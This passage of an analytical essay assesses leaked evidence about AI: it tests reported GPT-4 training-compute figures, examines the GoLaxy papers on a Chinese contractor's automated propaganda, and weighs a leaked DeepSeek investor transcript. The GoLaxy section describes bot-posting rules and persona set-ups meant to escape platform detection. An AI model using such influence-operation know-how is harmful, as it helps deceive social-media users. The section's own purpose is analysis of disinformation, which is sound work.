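| Chips | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | about 32 to 36% |
| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It had 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each, two of which processed any given token, plus 55 billion parameters used for every token. That makes 277 billion active parameters per token.

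### Two routes to the same number

The usual formula needs only two of these figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. In training, working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. For GPT-4, multiplying these six operations by 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

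The factor of 6 is an approximation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed counts for four models whose sizes are public, so we can test the formula against those counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token by the formula | Operations per token by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 billion | 155 billion |
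| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 billion | 250 billion |
| Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 432 billion | 394 billion |
| Llama-405B | 405 billion | 2,430 billion | 2,448 billion |

The formula is 19% too low for DeepSeek-V2, 10% too high for Qwen and almost exact for Llama. It leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which increases with the length of the text. Errors of this size hardly matter for a secret model, because the inputs are usually much less certain.

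The second route starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraFLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of this peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Patel and Wong also blamed frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. At 34% utilisation, 25,000 chips running for 95 days (8.2 million seconds) again give a total of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

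### What the agreement is worth

The two results show that the figures are consistent with each other. Carelessly invented figures would probably have failed this test, but someone who knew the formula could easily have invented figures that pass, by choosing a model size, a dataset, a number of chips and a duration, and then calculating the utilisation that makes them agree.

Something like this may have happened here without any intent to deceive. Dividing the formula's result by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives a utilisation of 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run, which are exactly the ends of the published range. Patel and Wong, or one of their sources, seem to have calculated the utilisation from the other figures. In that case the hardware estimate was derived from the formula's result and does not independently confirm it.

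Even then, the calculation has some value because it gives a believable utilisation. If the other figures had implied a utilisation of 5% or 90%, at least one of them would have been badly wrong, which would have been strong evidence against the leak. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the leak is accurate.

Patel and Wong also put the cost at about $63 million, at a rate of about $1 per chip-hour, which implies 63 million chip-hours. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days comes to between 54 and 60 million, but rounding could explain the gap. The article also contains a unit error. It gives about 560 teraFLOP for producing one token, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 gigaFLOP, a thousand times less. A reader pointed this out in the comments within hours. The error doesn't affect the compute estimate, though it would have ruined any calculation that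 started from the wrong figure.

Apparent confirmation from other sources is harder to judge. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. The Decoder took the July article as confirming most of what people like Hotz had shared. But 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each make eight pairs of 222 billion, so the June rumour may well be a garbled version of the same fact. Both reports could then have come from the same few people.

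Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. It calculated this from training hardware and duration, which OpenAI has not published, so its inputs probably come from the same reports or similar ones. Epoch AI also notes that the start-up Inflection claimed to have trained one of its models with 40% of GPT-4's compute. If that model took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. Inflection may have based its comparison on the leaked figures.

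ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said in a speech that training a model with trillions of parameters takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang could have known GPT-4's actual figure, but he didn't name the model and may have just wanted a round number.

GPT-4's speed is better evidence, because any customer could time it. A chip has to load every active parameter from memory to produce a token, which limits how large a model can be while still generating text as fast as people read. Patel and Wong put the practical limit at around 300 billion parameters for a server with eight H100s, the A100's successor. GPT-4 reached that speed at a low price, so it probably used far fewer than a trillion parameters per token. The limit isn't strict, since OpenAI could have spread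 the model over more chips.

### How errors carry through

Both formulas only multiply their inputs, so a percentage error in one input becomes the same percentage error in the result. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Estimate, in 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Figures as leaked | 2.2 |
| 20,000 chips instead of 25,000 | 1.7 |
| Another 2 trillion tokens for image training | 2.5 |
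| 50% utilisation instead of 34% | 3.2 |
| Two of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each | 3.4 |
| 13 trillion different tokens, each used twice | 4.4 |
| All 1.8 trillion parameters instead of the active ones | 14 |

Misunderstanding a figure causes larger errors in the table than measuring it badly. The 13 trillion tokens already include repeated data, since OpenAI reportedly trained on its text twice and its code four times. An analyst who doubled the token count to allow for repetition would double the compute estimate. Using total parameters instead of those active for each token makes the estimate more than six times too high. Whether to count the image training depends on which version of GPT-4 the analyst means, since OpenAI reportedly added it after training on text alone.

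The estimate also combines several uncertain inputs. Suppose the chip count could be off by 20%, the duration by 10% and the utilisation by 25%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual rule (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives a combined error of about 34%. If all three inputs come from one person who wanted the project to look big, they are probably all too high, and the estimate could be 1.65 times what it should be (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.25). The second calculation is more prudent when the figures come from a single anonymous source.

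### A control with published figures

An analyst can test the two routes on a model whose figures are public, such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

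An analyst who has only the chip-hours could take the hardware route by borrowing the 34% utilisation from the GPT-4 leak. The figures in Zhao and colleagues imply a peak of about 989 teraFLOP/s for the H800. Together, these inputs give 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 3% of the first estimate.

Some of this is luck. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek put the real utilisation at about 39%, which raises the hardware estimate to 3.9 × 10²⁴. But about 4% of the chip-hours went into later training stages, and the formula undercounts the operations per token for this model. After both corrections, the two routes give the same figure, 3.7 × 10²⁴. This suggests that either route is accurate to within about 20% when the inputs are right.

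The exact match after correction isn't independent evidence either. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. Multiplying this by 250 billion operations per token and dividing by the number of chips gives the reported speed per chip, so DeepSeek evidently calculated utilisation this way. The hours also look calculated, because the technical report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the 2.664 million hours it reports for the main training stage. Outsiders have to trust the company on the tokens and the hours, but the control is still much better evidence than the GPT-4 leak, because DeepSeek published the model and anyone can count its parameters.

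Mixing number formats can also distort the estimate. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed, but Zhao and colleagues state utilisation relative to the 16-bit peak. An analyst who combined their 39% with the 8-bit peak would double the estimate.

Careless copying can do more damage than any of this. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests automated fact-checking of AI-written reports, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousand times too many. The automated checker caught this error but, in the same answer, wrongly classed the $5.6 million training cost as an outside estimate missing from DeepSeek's paper. The paper gives $5.576 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, but the human reviewer marked the answer as right.

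### From compute to capability

If the leak is accurate, it shows how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but that figure can be a poor guide to a rival's capability. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 15% of the compute in the GPT-4 leak, yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims performance comparable to that of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. This is DeepSeek's own claim, and the report acknowledges that V3 was weaker on factual knowledge in English. But the weights are public, so outside testers would soon have exposed a large exaggeration. An analyst who knew only the two compute figures would have placed DeepSeek far behind OpenAI.

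Much of the difference comes from algorithmic efficiency. As developers find better designs, data and training methods, they need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI has measured how loosely compute and test scores are related by estimating models' compute from their scores. For models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the compute DeepSeek had used.

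Reinforcement learning has weakened the relationship further. After pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much larger gains from the later training. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, but it cautions that the figure is rough and depends on the test.

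GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI could improve a smaller model quickly with the new methods, while applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken time and experiments it could not spare. Before GPT-5, each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Anyone with the compute figures for both models who assumed that more compute meant a better model would have ranked them the wrong way round.

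The same comparison shows that a log of the final run leaves out the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI thinks that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projections, it puts the company's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours likewise exclude earlier research and the training of the reasoning model from which V3 learned some of its skills.

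A developer can also use compute after training, by letting a model work longer on each question. The same trained model then gets different scores depending on how long it works. For this reason, Epoch AI gave up estimating the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their scores.

Compute is still somewhat useful for comparing models, especially those of about the same age trained with similar methods, where a tenfold difference would usually matter. It can also show that a laboratory lacked the means to train a certain model at a certain time. In 2022, few organisations had 25,000 A100s to spare for three months. This is no longer a barrier for the largest developers. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest AI data centre could repeat the GPT-4 run more than 20 times a month.

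### Estimates for newer closed models

Public estimates for the closed models of 2026 are scarce. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than 20 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending this trend from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of July 2026, but GPT-5 had already fallen below the trend. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, since Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, slightly below GPT-5's 150.

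Existing compute estimates for closed models can differ widely. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Elsewhere, for what appears to be the same model, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At the speed and utilisation of DeepSeek's chips, this would mean between 1.2 and 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the low end is nearly twice the estimate from test scores. Unlike the utilisation in the GPT-4 leak, these two estimates come from different kinds of evidence, so their disagreement is a better guide to the uncertainty than the earlier agreement was.

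For 2026, outsiders know more about companies' total computing capacity than about the compute used to train individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. A developer's total capacity limits the size of any single training run, but the developer may use only a small part of it to train its best model.

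## The GoLaxy papers: undated files from a Chinese propaganda contractor

The leaked GPT-4 figures were fairly easy to test because they described one model at one time, but most leaked material is messier. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells software for monitoring public opinion and has been trying to automate propaganda on foreign social media. The pages include speeches, slides, software specifications, sales targets and research proposals, and most are undated. To judge GoLaxy's capability from them, an analyst has to work out when its staff wrote each page and whether it describes something that existed.

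### From a link to an archive

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US defence official now at Vanderbilt, a link to a set of PDFs. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein scanned the link for malware and pasted parts of the Chinese text into a language model to identify it. He then turned to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very sceptical. In August they revealed the papers in a newspaper essay. Journalists who had read the papers reported on them separately in The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released the papers themselves on 8 September.

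It is not known who first took the files. The New York Times reported that the leaker appeared to be an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions, but did not say what this was based on. When files from another Chinese contractor appeared online in February 2024 with a note from a supposedly dissatisfied insider, NPR (2024) pointed out that an intelligence service or a competitor could also have leaked them. The same is possible here. Whoever took GoLaxy's pages also chose which ones to take, so they are probably not representative of the company's documents.

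GoLaxy called the information about it "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and described itself as a purely independent business. Its claim of independence is hard to reconcile with corporate records. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) shows that government entities beneficially own almost a third of the company, and that its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker. This discrepancy makes the rest of GoLaxy's denial less credible.

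After reporters asked for comment, GoLaxy began deleting parts of its website, including a section on its government relationships. A firm that feared American sanctions might have done the same even if the leaked papers exaggerated its technology, so the deletions mainly support the claim that GoLaxy worked for the state. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of China's opinion-management industry, notes that the company had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients.

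Outside checks on the papers improved once they were public. In August, Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it could not verify them independently. Former US officials, however, told The New York Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. After the release, Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group, identified four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy operated. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) explains that engineers whose names and photographs appear in the papers had followed or befriended two of the accounts. Those connections would have been hard for a forger to arrange, even one who had copied the engineers' names.

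The dull pages also suggest that the papers are authentic. In a table of sales targets for 2020, GoLaxy assigned more than half of a 42-million-yuan target for security customers to salespeople it had not yet hired. It is hard to see why a forger would invent that. The papers are very likely genuine, but that does not establish whether GoLaxy was telling the truth in them.

### Putting undated pages in order

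Most of the dated pages come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. An undated page can't be older than the newest thing it mentions, so an analyst can start from that. The table shows the earliest possible dates for some of the papers GoLaxy's staff wrote, and the dates they left on others.

| Document | Evidence | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for research on "intelligent propaganda" | Latest item in a list of American military projects is from September 2017; no mention of the pandemic | 2018 or 2019 |
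| Slides on next steps | Mention the pandemic; propose work on Hong Kong's legislative election, held in December 2021 | 2020 or 2021 |
| Two versions of a speech to senior officials | Call Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 "recent" | second half of 2020, or soon after |
| Rules for scheduling bots | Dated | 23 November 2020 |
| One group's annual plan | Title gives the year 2021 | around the start of 2021 |
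| A client's list of monitoring needs abroad | Calls Twitter "X", its name since July 2023 | after July 2023 |
| Weekly report on Taiwan | Dated | 1 December 2023 |
| Requirements for an intelligence-monitoring system | Cover dated 6 March 2024; sample post inside is from 11 March | 11 March 2024 or later |

Evidence for a document's earliest possible date is usually much stronger than evidence for its latest. A page that calls Twitter "X" must have been written after the name change, but a page that says "Twitter" could come from 2020 or 2024, because many people kept using the old name. GoLaxy's requirements document still uses it in March 2024. Similarly, the research proposal doesn't mention the pandemic, but this is only weak evidence that it predates the pandemic, since the writers may have had no reason to mention it.

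Even a printed date needs checking. The date on the cover of the requirements document is five days earlier than a social media post that the document includes as an example, so somebody kept editing it after dating the cover. Five days hardly matter here, but in other files the gap could be years, because office workers often reuse an old document and forget to change the first page.

Version tables help when dates are missing. The design for a tool that analyses groups of social media users has a revision table with a blank date column, but the only version listed is 1.0. Its status is "newly created", which the table's key places before completion and review, so the page belongs to the start of the tool's development. Running totals can also help. A progress report on the company's user profiles counts more than 170,000 Twitter accounts that probably belong to people in Hong Kong, while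 both versions of the speech give 180,000. If the total only grew, the progress report is slightly older. That is a guess, because the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

Document types also suggest the order of the files. Within one project, a proposal normally comes before a requirements list, followed by a design, a progress report and finally the product's output. This order doesn't hold across projects, because in March 2024 GoLaxy was writing requirements for a new monitoring system while it already sold older ones.

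Readers of the papers seem to have combined a system from 2020 with a model from 2025, a common mistake that careful dating would have prevented. Axios wrote that GoLaxy had created artificial personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and had allegedly used them before Taiwan's election of January 2024 and against opposition to the Hong Kong law of 2020. DeepSeek has existed only since 2023 and released that model, R1, in January 2025, so any page about using DeepSeek must date from 2023 or later, and any page about using R1 must be later than both campaigns. The New York Times took its statement about DeepSeek from GoLaxy's website. The name "DeepSeek" does not appear in the machine-readable text of the leaked pages, though many of the pages are images.

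### Pitches, plans and working software

GoLaxy's staff describe their Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, as a four-part system that follows political events, picks out people to target, helps draft text, and posts it through accounts the company controls. The pages differ on whether all four parts existed, particularly when they were written for different purposes.

The boldest claims are in the speech, a sales pitch to the leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state institution that founded the company. In one version, GoLaxy's staff say the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence and the government's Hong Kong and Macao office already use parts of the technology. In the other, they admit the team has no national project or funding yet, has several hundred bot accounts, and has taken "only the first step". The two versions share examples and a closing appeal for support,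 so one is evidently a revision of the other, though it isn't clear which came first. Both could be true if the agencies were using GoLaxy's older monitoring tools and nobody was yet paying for the propaganda. An analyst with only the bolder version would have thought the company much further along.

Plans are easier to recognise, but readers still mistake them for achievements. The annual plan for 2021 sets aside 2020 and 2021 for settling the system's basic form, and 2022 and 2023 for finding its core users, which fits badly with a system already deployed across the security services. The plan names 23 people and the speech mentions more than 50, but the plan may cover only part of the team. Only one of the 23 was assigned to raising fake accounts, which the plan lists as a field still to be developed. Another project called for at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin,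 Taiwanese and English in ten scripted scenarios. According to The Online Citizen, the papers describe this as a plan, so they don't show that the personas existed.

The papers include no contracts showing that somebody paid, but a client list on page 379 includes China's internet regulator, the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit in Fuzhou responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The Wire China found other official customers, among them the Communist Party's internet offices in Qinghai and Tibet and a buyer called "A Unit", a name that military and intelligence agencies often use to hide their identity in procurement records. This evidence makes it very likely that GoLaxy sold something to the state, but it doesn't show that the customers bought GoPro. They may have bought monitoring, which is the company's ordinary business.

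The best evidence of working software comes from notes that engineers wrote for each other. The bot rules from November 2020 prevent an account from repeating a message within four hours. They also make it wait five minutes after each post, which the scheduling software is supposed to extend to ten. Likes and follows have to be hours apart, partly because the team has too few internet addresses. Engineers without bots would probably not have needed such rules. The rules also give a rough limit on output. At one post every ten minutes, 300 accounts could publish at most 43,200 posts a day, and far fewer if they had to pass for humans.

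Data collection was further along. The progress report on user profiles gives exact totals, including 32,148,771 Twitter accounts, and the internal network addresses where colleagues could try the software. The New York Times found daily totals in the papers of four million posts from X but only 10,000 from Facebook. The gap is believable, because someone inventing figures to impress a customer would probably have given Facebook a bigger number.

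The papers contain almost no evidence of any effect on the public. The bolder speech claims that GoPro has "already produced certain political effects", but places them in "relevant state departments". On its face, this means that Chinese officials had taken notice, not that anyone in Hong Kong or Taiwan had changed their mind. The text-drafting part is also easy to misread today, because in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, it consisted of tools that helped a human writer by continuing a sentence, rewording a draft or putting together a longer text.

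The papers make it very likely that GoLaxy ran a large collection system by the end of 2020, and likely that it posted through a few hundred accounts. They are poor evidence that it ever had personas that could argue on their own.

### The number 117

GoLaxy's claim about the US Congress shows how a figure from a leaked document can change in news reports. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy claimed to have virtual profiles of 117 current and former members. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) put the number at 117 or more sitting lawmakers, and The Record at 117 or more Republicans. According to The Online Citizen, Doublethink Lab's interpretation was that an American election dashboard held data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023 and had 535 voting members. On that interpretation, 117 is the number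 of the Congress, not a count of the people profiled.

A reader may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people, an easy mistake in a hurried translation. Or one page may list 117 names while another refers to the 117th Congress. Counting the names would show which explanation is right. The reporters saw only Republicans among the representatives listed, which suggests that their pages were not a full directory. If Doublethink Lab is right, GoLaxy's list was much longer than the headlines said but also older, and two elections had changed the membership of Congress by August 2025.

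A profile's value also depends on its contents. In the requirements document of March 2024, GoLaxy's product staff planned to take basic facts about people from Wikidata, a free public database, and election news from the American broadcaster ABC's website. They noted that the company did not yet have a database of events and that the requirements for several analysis functions were undecided. The dashboard was still a specification eight months before the US presidential election. Former officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

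### Hong Kong and Taiwan

The reports about Hong Kong combine monitoring with action. The New York Times wrote that GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and then sent out messages that played down opposition to the security law. In the leaked speech, 180,000 is the number of Hong Kong users under observation, from whom the software picked out about 3,000 people involved in the dispute and more than 100 opinion leaders. The bolder version adds that GoPro can hit back quickly once it has found its targets, but this describes a function rather than a particular campaign. It also suggests quoting Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic response against Western critics. According to the Times, GoLaxy tried this with fake Facebook accounts, apparently with little effect.

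The papers include a finished product on Taiwan, a weekly report dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. It covers 634,448 posts and reactions, and its subtotals for news media and social platforms add up exactly to its total for posts. GoLaxy's analysts end the report with advice to their side, including a suggestion to mobilise a "cyber army" against the governing party's attacks on its main opponent. The report is good evidence that GoLaxy had a working monitoring service and that its analysts recommended an online campaign. It is not known whether anybody acted on the advice, and The New York Times could not tell from the papers whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to write and spread propaganda automatically.

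The report's quality can also be checked against the election result. The analysts thought that Ko Wen-je, the third-party candidate, would probably be marginalised, and put his support below 20%. He won about 26% of the vote. One forecast proves little, but this one suggests that collecting hundreds of thousands of posts a week doesn't guarantee a good understanding of voters.

### Vanderbilt's reading and later checks

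Vanderbilt's researchers drew the strongest conclusions. Their August essay called AI propaganda "operational, sophisticated" and already able to change how people manipulate opinion on a large scale. *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson's web page for the archive, likewise describes a company that deploys such propaganda "at scale". Some of these conclusions rest on the pitches, which were written to get money. In October both men appeared on an episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) that covered how hard it is to measure the effect of such operations.

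Ohlberg came to a more modest conclusion in April 2026, after comparing the papers with procurement records, company websites and Chinese press reports. She found that many firms, including GoLaxy, sell similar monitoring services to thousands of government offices. Much of the supposedly "smart" commenting software on this market mainly helps managers assign tasks to human commenters and check their work. Ohlberg thinks fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing. She also reports that the accounts researchers had traced to GoLaxy were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns.

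This is a better estimate than Vanderbilt's, mainly because records from a whole industry show what is normal. A claim that sounds extraordinary in one company's slides may be standard advertising among its competitors. But the estimate is only partly independent, because Ohlberg also used the leaked papers and Doublethink Lab's analysis of them. It is weakest on military and intelligence work, where GoLaxy might be most capable, because those buyers usually don't publish what they purchase. Ohlberg also warns against underestimating these firms, since even crude bots can flood a discussion at a sensitive moment.

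A second leak provides much better evidence. In September 2025, 500 gigabytes of files appeared online from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) used more than 7,000 of these files, including recordings of network traffic and detailed logs. Such logs are evidence of a working system, and they are usually dated. There is also evidence that the system is in use. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports a researcher's finding that Geedge employees in China manage it remotely for clients.

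But the size of the leak helps more with some questions than with others. Geedge was also trying to use language models to predict who might threaten the government, and the evidence for this work consists of minutes and progress reports. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, concede that the system's current capabilities are unclear. In files from 2024, they found researchers discussing "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run AI models, and then moving towards simpler methods that look up stored facts. They conclude that American export controls probably slowed the work.

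That is plausible, and minutes meant for colleagues are more trustworthy on such a point than a sales pitch. But engineers often complain about equipment when they want a bigger budget, and they may have preferred the simpler methods anyway because they are cheaper and easier to check. Benson and Goldstein also use the finding to argue for tighter export controls, so a second reading by someone with no position on the policy would help.

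### What a paper's age costs

Even a truthful, correctly dated page describes the past. Suppose that the length of task that frontier models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A year contains three doublings, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a one-year-old paper describes a frontier one eighth as far along as today's. For any other age, the formula is:

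growth since the paper = 2^(age in months ÷ doubling time in months)

The table applies it to three of GoLaxy's papers as of September 2025, when the archive opened, with a slower doubling time for comparison.

| Paper | Age | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements document, March 2024 | 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| Taiwan report, December 2023 | 21 months | 38-fold | 8-fold |
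| Bot rules, November 2020 | 57 months | about 20,000-fold | about 280-fold |

For a paper nearly five years old, any estimate of how far the frontier has moved since depends so heavily on the assumed doubling time that it is useless. Uncertainty about the date also makes the estimate unreliable. If an analyst can only place a page within a two-year period, the estimate can vary by a factor of 64, assuming a four-month doubling time.

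These figures also apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier. GoLaxy is not one of them, so it would be a mistake to multiply its 2023 abilities by 38. A contractor improves in jumps, when a better model it can afford becomes available. This happened with R1, because DeepSeek published the weights and anyone could run the model. Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease these firms' shortage of staff who write foreign languages well. A company years behind in writing fluent English could have caught up with much of the industry in a few weeks, far faster than it would have by improving steadily.

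Other parts of the business hardly depend on the model. Each of GoLaxy's personas posts from a single device with a stable internet address, to hide the coordination from platforms. Ten times as many personas need roughly ten times as many devices and addresses, however good the text is. The papers also mention limited funding and trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. At Geedge, a shortage of chips may have held back research while frontier AI was advancing quickly.

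An analyst updating an old paper can treat the quality of the text and the number of accounts separately. The quality has probably risen to that of the best model the rival can obtain, and outsiders can test that model themselves if its weights are public. The number of accounts depends on money and on how well the platforms detect them, so raising the old figure of a few hundred requires new evidence, such as account removals or procurement records.

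## The leaked DeepSeek investor meeting of May 2026

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly spent about four hours in an online meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. In it he discusses how many chips DeepSeek has, how many Huawei has promised it, and how far Chinese models are behind American ones, which DeepSeek does not normally disclose. The speaker, date and audience are much clearer than in the GoLaxy papers, which many people produced over several years, but no audio has become public, so outsiders can't check the transcript against a recording.

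### From a video call to a PDF

DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time. A Chinese article translated in the China newsletter Sinocism (2026) puts the total at more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang invested 20 billion yuan and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. The battery maker CATL, NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and a state AI fund invested smaller sums. By 18 June, five weeks before the leak, the news site ChainCatcher had described the fundraising and an investor meeting at which Liang spoke. The meeting therefore very probably took place, whether or not the transcript is accurate.

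Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the leak to 23 July. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, reported that a PDF of the purported transcript had begun circulating on the Chinese internet the night before its report. There are several Chinese versions, including one laid out as a dialogue and another divided into 118 items. The article that Sinocism translated describes its text as a lightly edited record of a conversation lasting more than three hours. Some links to copies on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, soon went dead, either because DeepSeek complained or perhaps because the platform acted on its own. The dead links don't establish that the transcript is genuine, since a forgery could have disappeared just as quickly.

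English readers are one step further from the original. Sinocism had an AI model translate the text and then edited it. The Low Down published selected questions and answers because it found parts of the transcript sensitive, and its selection leaves out the chip numbers. Fred Gao's translation comes with a warning about transcription errors, and OODA Loop reproduced its introduction. All these versions probably go back to a single recording, so they can't confirm one another.

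At least one person also edited the text as it was passed along. In the full Chinese dialogue, asterisks replace the name of a company whose open-source policy Liang criticises. The chip numbers remain, although the host had specifically asked the investors not to pass them on.

DeepSeek is not known to have publicly confirmed or denied the transcript. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions about it, and Bloomberg had not verified it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that DeepSeek had suspended talks on a further funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. That is some evidence that the transcript is genuine, because although a founder might be just as angry about an invented transcript, he could easily deny it.

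### Misheard names

The text itself is better evidence, mainly because of its mistakes. In one passage an investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching "Office level" and "MIS level". The Low Down says in a note that "MILES" is Miles, a DeepSeek training framework. A more natural reading is that the investor meant Mythos and Opus, two models from the American company Anthropic, and that speech-recognition software transcribed the names wrongly. Liang replies that "Office" is a fairly certain target, while "MIS" is only a goal. This answer makes sense for two rival models but not for a tool DeepSeek already has. Another investor mentions "MILOS" and then asks whether a larger DeepSeek model would match "O4.7", presumably Claude Opus 4.7.

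A reader who relies on the note's explanation would miss one of the transcript's most specific comparisons with an American laboratory. A second mishearing may hide another such comparison. Liang expects DeepSeek's models with about 50 billion active parameters to end up close to "the current wave of open source", but far behind "its" large unpublished model. Open source has no single owner with an unpublished model, so Liang may have said "Opus". If he did, he was predicting that DeepSeek would roughly match the model Anthropic was selling, but not Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the general public.

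The word "AI" seems to be a mistake in places. In the text, Liang predicts that China will be about level with foreign countries in "AI" within a year or two, and may have substitutes for foreign models this year. He adds that this is not yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. Elsewhere he describes agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, as this year's step towards AGI. He probably said "agents" in the forecast too, which would make it much narrower.

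These errors make a forgery less likely, since someone typing an invented transcript would have little reason to spell Mythos three different ways. A careful forger could have read a script aloud to speech-recognition software, or asked a language model to add mistakes. But the transcript also has Liang wrongly predicting that DeepSeek's next release will come around the end of June. The official version of V4 Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, arrived only at the end of July (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). A forger working in mid-July, when June had already passed, would probably have chosen a safer date. The transcript very likely comes from a recording of the real meeting, though any single word in it is less certain.

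### What the investors knew and wanted to hear

Liang had less reason to exaggerate than GoLaxy's staff, who were asking for support without a funded project. He was providing about 40% of the round's money himself, and he was not making a first pitch to strangers. In the transcript, one investor already speaks of "this investment" as a sign of support for Liang's mission, and the round closed in June, according to Fortune.

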